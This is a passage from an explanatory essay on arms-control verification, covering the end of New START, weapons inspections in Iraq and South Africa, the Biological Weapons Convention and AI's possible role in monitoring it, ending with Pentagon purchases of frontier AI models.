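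This left each side dependent on its national technical means. In a report covering 2024, the US State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded it at times. Inspections would have given the department a much firmer basis for that judgement.

### After 5 February 2026

The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that no dialogue was taking place.

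Moscow had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and says it never received a reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The offer would not have restored inspections. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, which says its arsenal is far too small for it to take part. Russia wants Britain's and France's weapons taken into account. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

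Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but contains no limits, data exchanges or inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

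The sentence about nuclear war comes from Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting in Geneva in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping prepare the way for the INF Treaty two years later. That is a weak reason for optimism now, because American and Soviet negotiators were already holding formal arms talks in 1985. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue with the Americans, with or without China, Kommersant reported. On 26 November the Russian agency Bashinform (2026) quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying no separate three-way consultations had been scheduled, although the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves.

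By the end of November, nothing had replaced New START. The president of the UN General Assembly said strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). This overstates how continuous the earlier limits were. The first SALT agreement on offensive missiles lapsed in 1977, its successor never entered into force, and START I took effect only in 1994. In between, the superpowers mostly observed limits voluntarily and monitored each other by satellite.

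The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Russia and the United States still follow some Cold War practices, such as warning each other of missile launches and keeping risk reduction centres open day and night. It suggests adding China to both arrangements, and points out that Beijing voluntarily announced missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. In a more ambitious step, all three countries could promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach anyway, but the Council warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

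On 18 November the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, published an analysis of satellite pictures taken in June. It concluded that Russia might have begun deploying its new Sarmat missile at a base in Siberia, according to CafeF's *Phương Tây giật mình*. Russian sources say that each missile can carry up to 15 warheads. Ten missiles could therefore carry anywhere from 10 to 150, and satellite pictures cannot show how many because the nose cones cover the warheads.

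## Iraq's weapons programmes and their inspectors, 1991–2003

Missile inspectors in the Cold War mostly checked sites that the other side had declared, but inspectors in Iraq had to look for weapons that the government denied having. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they missed a large nuclear weapons programme. Verification later failed in the opposite way. Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons by 2003 but could not convince the United States that it had done so, and the United States invaded.

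### The missed programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they inspected not much more than a quarter of the site. They had no routine right to enter the rest.

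On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agency announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards, according to Hansard (1990). This was correct, but Iraq had already planned to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium that it held as fuel for research reactors. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to divert the fuel after the November inspection and have the metal for a bomb ready by April 1991, but the war interrupted the plan.

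Iraq had also secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in a reactor that the inspectors visited, and separated plutonium from it, as recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). It obtained only about six grams, and a bomb needs several kilograms.

Most of the programme, however, was in places the inspectors never saw. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) explains that governments had expected treaty members to keep their promises, so the agency's job was to check what states declared. The rules were indeed weak, though Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, had a reason to blame them.

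### What inspectors found, and how

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the rest. Iraq first declared that it had nothing nuclear to report. Nine days later it admitted to some nuclear material and buildings but, according to FAS, left out all its enrichment plants and its bomb design centre at Al Atheer.

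The first nuclear team arrived in May. Allied bombs had wrecked Tuwaitha, and Iraqi workers had stripped the ruins of equipment and apparently scattered debris to hide what the buildings had been for. The Iraqis said they made transformers at another site, Tarmiya, but the inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for that.

Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, which separate uranium-235 by bending a beam of uranium in a magnetic field. The United States had used calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War but later gave them up as inefficient. The inspectors had been looking for gas centrifuges instead.

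The second team tried to find the magnets. Iraqi officials kept the team out of one army camp for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time it got in. It then arrived unannounced at another camp, where guards again refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others drove after the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with calutron parts, many of them uncovered.

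On 7 July, under threat of further action by the Security Council, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. In September another team, using intelligence tips, seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a car park for days, in front of television cameras, but the inspectors kept a progress report describing work on an implosion bomb.

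Ordinary safeguards inspectors could hardly have done this. They could not arrive at an army camp without warning, and governments had given them little intelligence before 1991. The inspectors of 1991 also had the Security Council's backing and were dealing with a defeated country. They had a new technique too: wiping surfaces with cloth and analysing the particles, because enrichment leaves traces that are hard to clean away.

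The biological programme took longer to uncover. Iraq claimed that its main germ factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed. According to the Washington Institute, a panel of experts convened by UNSCOM concluded in April or May 1995 that Iraq had a full-scale programme. Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. People often credit the discovery to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, but he did not defect until that August. His defection did prompt Iraq to hand over a mass of documents it had been hiding.

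### The weapons Iraq could not account for

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared, along with many of the records. Baute calls this Iraq's most damaging act of concealment. The Arms Control Association notes that Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had destroyed much of the evidence it needed. UN teams later dug in the desert for fragments, trying to count the destroyed missiles and bombs.

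The nuclear account was easier to settle because uranium and plutonium are measurable and hard to make. By December 1998 the IAEA had removed all the bomb material and accounted for everything important to the programme, according to the Acronym Institute. The biological and chemical accounts had much larger gaps. An Iraqi air force document showed that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days* lists this gap and adds that Iraq had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed the 8,500 litres of anthrax it admitted making. Such gaps might equally be due to hidden weapons or poor wartime record-keeping.

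UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and no inspectors with its powers returned for almost four years. The IAEA still made routine visits to check sealed uranium, but warned that these visits did not provide the assurance the Security Council wanted (IAEA). American intelligence had few sources inside Iraq, but *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a CIA paper from October 2002, stated that most elements of the biological programme were "larger and more advanced than they were before the Gulf war".

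The intelligence failure before 1991 made the one before the 2003 war more likely, because American analysts knew that Iraq had fooled them and did not find the lack of evidence reassuring. Their caution was reasonable up to a point, but they kept treating inspections as nearly worthless after they had become very good. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a country has hidden weapons. A search that finds nothing should lower that estimate only to 78 per cent if inspectors would find such weapons one time in ten, but to 44 per cent if they would find them four times in five.

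Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, working for the IAEA and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM. In two months they carried out more than 350 inspections with unfettered access, according to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003). They found no weapons of mass destruction, but they did find missiles that flew somewhat beyond the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying these in March 2003. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but needed more time. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

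### Why Saddam did not clear himself

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, questioned captured officials and read their papers. Its final report, named after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, came out in autumn 2004. The chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991". Saddam's main aim from then on was to end UN sanctions, after which he meant to rebuild some of the weapons. He had no written plan, and his subordinates inferred his wishes from occasional remarks.

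The report names Iran as the main reason Saddam wanted such weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives. He therefore needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to suspect that he had not. According to RFE/RL, many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had the weapons.

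Much of this comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and the investigators warned that some had tried to shift blame. The evidence that Saddam feared Iran is strong, but it is less clear that he obstructed inspectors to bluff, since his government undercut any bluff by repeatedly declaring that it had no banned weapons. Saddam did tell an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to keeping inspectors out, but he was by then a prisoner with his own reputation to consider.

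Doubt about the weapons gave the Bush administration its main public argument for war. Iraq had lied in 1991, so its later denials persuaded few people, and the bombs and anthrax it had not accounted for made it seem to still have an arsenal. It is less clear whether proof of disarmament would have prevented the invasion, because the United States had made removing Saddam its official policy in 1998 and some officials wanted him gone whatever weapons he had.

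### Coe and Vaynman's model

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer another explanation of Iraq's behaviour as part of a general theory. They ask why states pay for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off, and argue that the obstacle is the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, in their view, because a government can remove that fear by letting in enough inspectors.

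In the model, two states dispute something they can divide. State B might arm, which would let it demand a larger share. State A wants to prevent this and keep as much as it can. In each round, A either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers B a share. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to spend money on arming, which may fail. Without a deal, B refuses monitoring and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds at a cost. A deal saves those costs, and A can use the saving to reward B for staying unarmed.

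B will keep its side of the deal only if cheating is likely enough to lose it that reward. If B stays closed to inspectors, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *S* is the total saving from the deal, *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *τ* is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, and *δ* is the weight the states give to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

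Suppose, for illustration, that everything in dispute is worth 1 per round, *δ* is 0.9, *S* is 1, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.05. If an attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success, A must be able to detect at least 38 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, the minimum rises to 93 per cent. A country that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer watching. Iraq was such a country because it still had its weapons scientists.

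If A's satellites and spies cannot give it the required chance of detecting cheating, B has to admit inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help A win a war. If they learn too much, A will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse to let them in. An agreement with inspections therefore needs enough openness to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A can exploit what it sees. Suppose A needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating. If B can safely allow inspections that give A up to a 70 per cent chance, any level between the two will work. If B's safe limit is 40 per cent, no level will work, and the two states will arm or fight although both would prefer a deal.

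In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also prove in their online appendix that, without a deal, B stays closed to inspectors to protect its position in a conflict, even when A knows that B is arming. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state possesses banned weapons.

In the basic model, A may miss cheating but never detects cheating that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a small chance of false alarms would not change their results, but that a larger one would make deals harder because B might be punished even if it complied. Iraq's situation in 2002 seems closer to the case with the larger chance.

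### The evidence from Iraq and elsewhere

In the 1990s the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such places. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. In captured recordings, Saddam and his advisers discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

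American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and failed to see that Saddam was afraid. His fear was reasonable, because many of the targets that American and British aircraft bombed in December 1998 belonged to the services that protected him.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the later 1990s better than the years before. Iraq was hiding calutrons at army camps in 1991 and a germ weapons programme until 1995. The theory also doesn't easily explain the last few months before the war, when Iraq let inspectors into the palaces and the United States invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is more convincing than the second. They also reject the idea that Saddam was bluffing Iran, citing research that found no evidence for it, but his statement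 to the FBI is some evidence. He may well have feared both Iranian soldiers and American-backed plotters.

Coe and Vaynman also study arms control between the world wars and during the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so nobody needed inspectors. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that these would reveal how few military supplies it had. In the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, once the superpowers could count silos by satellite. They accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles only after finding procedures that exposed fewer secrets.

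A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but it relied on experts and equipment lent by governments. Its successor, UNMOVIC, used inspectors employed by the UN, and the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002) describes it as closer to the rest of the UN system than to the major Western countries.

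### South Africa opens its books

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. By the time of his speech, IAEA inspectors had been checking the country's declared uranium for more than a year, but South Africa had not told them what much of it had been for.

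De Klerk invited the inspectors to go wherever they reasonably wanted. Their main task was to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made and whether all of it was still there. They went through years of the enrichment plant's daily operating records and interviewed the people who had run it. An inspector who worked in both countries recalls this "completeness problem" in an interview published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory. South Africa had destroyed most of its bomb designs before the announcement, and the uranium figures did not match perfectly at first. The agency still concluded that it had no reason to think the declaration incomplete or to doubt that the programme had ended.

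Small errors in such an account could still hide enough uranium for a bomb, so the inspectors' confidence depended partly on South Africa's behaviour. It had kept its production records and let its staff talk to them. It also had much less to fear from openness than Saddam did, because no foreign power was trying to use the inspections to overthrow de Klerk. His government was already negotiating its own replacement and wanted to be accepted abroad.

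### New powers for inspectors

PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the next reform to experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. Inspectors' samples had contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their ordinary safeguards agreements. States that do so must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take samples.

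Baute argues, probably rightly, that with such powers inspectors would have stopped Iraq from using undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq's use of Tarmiya would have been harder to stop, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there. The protocol also lets a state protect commercial and military secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment, which makes the protocol more acceptable to governments but inspections less revealing. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

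The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further on paper. A member accused of cheating has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, even at an undeclared site. The convention's governing council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, but it can then negotiate over access and need not let them into the site until 108 hours after they land. That delay might be enough to move a few shells, but probably not to remove every trace of a factory. The state can also cover sensitive equipment or let the inspectors into only some rooms, chosen at random.

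No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has repeatedly accused other members of breaking it. A government that requests one may have to reveal the source of its suspicions. If the inspectors find nothing, it will look foolish and the accused state will appear innocent. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which would carry out the inspections, has so far only practised them in exercises.

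## Military biotechnology under the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001–2026

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its 189 parties have only a support unit in Geneva with about four staff. A government today could exploit this gap to break the treaty in secret, as the Soviet Union did, but it might not need to, because the treaty leaves a good deal of secret work legal.

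### A test of purpose

Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It names no organisms, and the ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow the same strain to fill bombs. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Its advantage is that it also covers germs that nobody had discovered or made when diplomats wrote the treaty, including any designed with a computer.

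A second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work.

Neither paragraph mentions research. A government may study what makes a germ dangerous as long as it does not "develop" a weapon, and the treaty does not define where research ends and development begins.

The purpose test makes secret defensive work ambiguous. Scientists who design a vaccine or a detector need to know what an enemy might use, and the surest way to find out may be to make a small amount of it. An attacker would start the same way, so only purpose separates the two programmes in their early stages. They should look different later, because an attacker needs large quantities and a means of delivery. A government can make its defensive purpose more believable by publishing results and inviting foreign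 scientists in, but it also has a good reason not to, because a published study of its vaccines' weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to evade them.

### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biological research projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb that it feared was for sale abroad. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It had used the factory to make harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified. Russia had not handed over a sample, and the agency wanted to know whether the American vaccine would work against the strain.

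The government argued that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. They involved small quantities, Clear Vision and Bacchus used no dangerous germs, and officials said the model bomb lacked a fuse and other parts that a working weapon needs. Each project also addressed a threat that others had created or might create.

Critics focused on the bomb, arguing that no party may build a germ bomb for any reason because the second paragraph of Article I makes no exception for protective work. Defenders could answer that the CIA had not designed its copies for hostile purposes. The dispute is partly about whether "designed" refers to the object's function or its maker's intent, and the text can be read either way. Officials in the Clinton administration, which had started the work, had disagreed among themselves about whether the bomb was legal.

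The critics also asked how Washington would have reacted to finding a copied germ bomb in an Iranian laboratory. It would hardly have accepted the explanation that the Iranians were only studying the threat. The comparison shows that a claim of defensive purpose gives little assurance to anyone outside the government making it, though it does not prove that the project was illegal.

Bacchus seems the easiest of the three to defend, and Jefferson was probably lawful if the quantities stayed small. The legality of Clear Vision is much more doubtful. No court or international body has ruled on any of them, and the United States had not mentioned them in its annual declarations to the other parties.

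Such work continued after the exposure. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, killing five people, the United States spent far more on biodefence and built a centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland to assess biological threats. A 2004 presentation on the centre's plans listed growing, modifying, storing and dispersing pathogens, all of which a weapons programme would also involve.

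### Secret biology with AI

AI makes the early stages of such work faster and harder to detect. In August 2026 the Brazilian diplomat who chairs the convention's working group cited reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Washington Post* article, reports that new models are getting steadily better at complex biological research and that Pentagon specialists are analysing billions of possible antibody changes to prepare for new forms of coronavirus. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) treats AI as a tool for both creating biological threats and countering them.

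A government could lawfully train a model on classified data to predict which future pathogens its vaccines would fail to stop, and keep the results secret. Article I of the Convention covers agents and weapons, not computer predictions. If officials wanted the predictions in order to build a weapon, the same work would arguably count as development and break the treaty. Outsiders could not tell which purpose the work served, and they would have little to notice because it needs no fermenters or test animals.

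That advantage lasts only while the work stays on the computer. Experts cited by UNN still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biological systems. To get a usable weapon, a state would have to test and produce it, which would require laboratories, supplies and staff, much as it did for the Soviet Union.

### How the verification protocol collapsed

The parties came closest to creating an inspectorate in 2001. A group open to all of them had been negotiating a protocol since 1995, and that spring its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their main biodefence facilities, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and could have investigated suspected violations.

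The draft protocol already had opponents. Several developing countries considered Western export controls on biological equipment discriminatory and wanted it to restrain them, while Western governments thought the controls helped stop proliferation. Still, dozens of countries were ready to finish the negotiations. On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft even with amendments. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

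Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. A visit could fail to expose a weapons programme, because a cheat would prepare carefully for it, and still let an observant visitor learn a valuable process from an honest drug company. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington believed that deterring cheating required more openness than it could safely allow.

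The secrets at risk included the three projects. The *New York Times* reported that, according to administration officials, the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Drug companies had also lobbied against intrusive visits, and many remembered the Russian inspection of Pfizer.

The Obama administration maintained the Bush administration's opposition to a binding protocol. Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state under Obama, said that such a protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security" (quoted in Tucker, *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*). Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

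That conclusion is too strong if it means inspections would be useless, because inspectors in Russia and Iraq found evidence that satellites had missed. Inspections could not have ruled out a small programme, but they would have made a large one much riskier to run.

### Annual declarations

Without a protocol, the parties rely mainly on confidence-building measures agreed in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Every year each government is supposed to declare its high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and vaccine plants. It should also describe any offensive or defensive programme it has had since 1946. The biodefence section covers aims, funding and contractors, as well as studies of what makes germs dangerous. A government that filled in the form honestly would therefore have to mention an AI project on that subject, at least in outline.

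Governments have made a political commitment to submit these declarations, but they face no penalty for leaving something out or not replying. The number submitting each year rose from only about 70 around 2010 to roughly 100 in recent years, a little over half the parties. Many allow only other member governments to read their declarations, although the United States has published its own since 2010.

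Nobody checks the contents of the declarations. A false declaration could even help a cheating state by making it look cooperative. The declarations are still of some use because other governments and independent researchers can compare them with imports, publications and satellite images.

### Accusations and denials

The U.S. government sets out its suspicions in an annual State Department report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), the department reported that China's military had continued during 2024 to research germs and toxins with potential military uses and was using AI in that research. The department also raised concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran.

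The department has been more confident about some of the four than others. In the 2021 to 2024 editions, it said outright that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. About China, it mainly said that it could not establish whether an old programme had ended, and it cited papers on potent toxins by scientists at Chinese military medical institutes. Such papers are weak evidence of a weapons programme, because armies also study toxins to protect their soldiers, and a government hiding a weapon would probably not let its scientists publish.

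China replies that it has never had an offensive programme, that it keeps its obligations and that the United States is the country blocking verification. The last point is largely true of 2001. Iran, North Korea and Russia also deny having biological weapons. According to official American remarks published by the National Defense University, President Putin has gone back to denying that even the Soviet programme existed, although Yeltsin had admitted to it.

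In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Russia called a consultative meeting of the treaty's parties, which reached no agreed conclusion. It then became the first state to take a complaint under the treaty to the UN Security Council. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

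Fluegel calls the Russian claims disinformation, and Russia produced no convincing evidence for them. But the UN Security Council settled the matter by a vote, without sending investigators. It would handle an American complaint no better, because Russia or China could veto an investigation of itself.

### The working group

At the 2022 review conference, the parties agreed to discuss verification for the first time in 21 years and set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group was meant to finish in December 2025 but failed to agree on a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. Russia then blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting.

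The ninth session took place in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily accounts by an independent observer. This overstates their progress, because several delegations had refused on the first morning to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal meetings, and none of the agreed text counts unless every government accepts the whole report.

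The hardest issues remain unresolved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, which also divided delegates before 2001. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refused export licences, while exporting countries want the final say. Delegates also disagree about how far future bodies should have to decide by consensus and what the annual meeting may decide. The United States objected to letting donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer members. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's direction in recent sessions.

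The American delegation questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures, and India wanted any arrangement to treat all parties equally. Delegates settled most of the report's verification section on the last day. Its main result would be another working group to discuss what verification might involve, so adopting the report would not start any inspections.

The tenth and last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's notice *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The next review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some delegates are wondering whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The Protocol bans only the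 use of biological weapons, not their possession, so relying on it would help investigators after an attack but do little to expose a secret programme.

### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the US government had resisted verification for 24 years. Fluegel writes that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

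The administration did not explain how the system would work. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of the treaty talks, notes that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 meetings. It held a lunchtime event instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, which called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI.

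Fluegel argues that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. The advice was sensible in December 2025, when an American president had just endorsed verification in principle. Eight months later, the United States objected to binding measures, which suggests that the opening was small or that its delegation in Geneva had no instructions to use it.

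### What AI could find

AI could help outsiders monitor states with or without Trump's system. Most obviously, it could search more public information than human analysts can read, including scientific papers, patents, job advertisements, company records and customs data. NTI recommends using AI to pick out signs of illicit work and is planning a pilot project.

Software could search the records of thousands of companies for mismatches like the one in Iraq's imports of growth medium. It could also detect when a group of specialists suddenly stopped publishing. Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that this had happened with research on nuclear fission.

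Such searches are difficult because violations are rare. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories worldwide do relevant work and ten of them hide a weapons project. Software that flags nine of those ten, and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the rest, will produce 9 correct warnings and about 200 false ones, so more than 95 per cent of the laboratories it flags will be innocent. Inspectors could visit all 209, but the convention has no inspectors, and a government that publicly accused 200 innocent laboratories would soon lose credibility. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can improve how members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

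*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, an institute at the US National Defense University, warns that the algorithms used to judge compliance could be modified to subvert the monitoring. A cheating state with a copy of the software could also rearrange its purchases until they no longer triggered a warning. Keeping the software secret would make this harder, but Russia and China would have little reason to trust accusations based on secret American software.

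AI may be more useful for attribution, which means working out who made a germ after its release. In a public competition in 2020, the best programs were right about four times in five when naming the laboratory that had engineered a piece of DNA. But they had been trained on samples that laboratories had deposited in a public collection, and a secret weapons laboratory would not contribute any. Genetic evidence can also be inconclusive. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI traced the spores to a flask at a US Army biodefence laboratory and concluded that a scientist there had sent the letters, but in 2011 a panel of the US National Academies found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

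None of these methods can establish intent, which Article I makes decisive. Better data may show that a military laboratory has modified a germ and how much of it has been made. Large stocks or filled bombs would leave little doubt about the purpose. For small amounts, the purpose depends on what officials intend to do next, and they may not have decided. The American officials who argued over Clear Vision knew what the CIA was building and why, but still could not agree on whether the treaty allowed it.

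## Frontier AI models in the American and Chinese armed forces, 2024–2026

The Pentagon has announced most of its purchases of frontier AI models, usually within days, whereas the CIA hid its copied germ bomb until a newspaper exposed it. The Pentagon has been much less open about how it adapts and uses the models. The Chinese armed forces announce less, though some evidence of their activity is also public.

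### Purchases in the open

In January 2024 OpenAI dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published rules, and journalists noticed within days. That November, Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on a network for secret information. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which Klare's *AI Goes to War* (2026) describes as the amount awarded.

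Officials said little about how they would test the models. Jack Shanahan, who had led a predecessor of the AI office, told DefenseScoop that in that job he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt obliged to tell people about testing.

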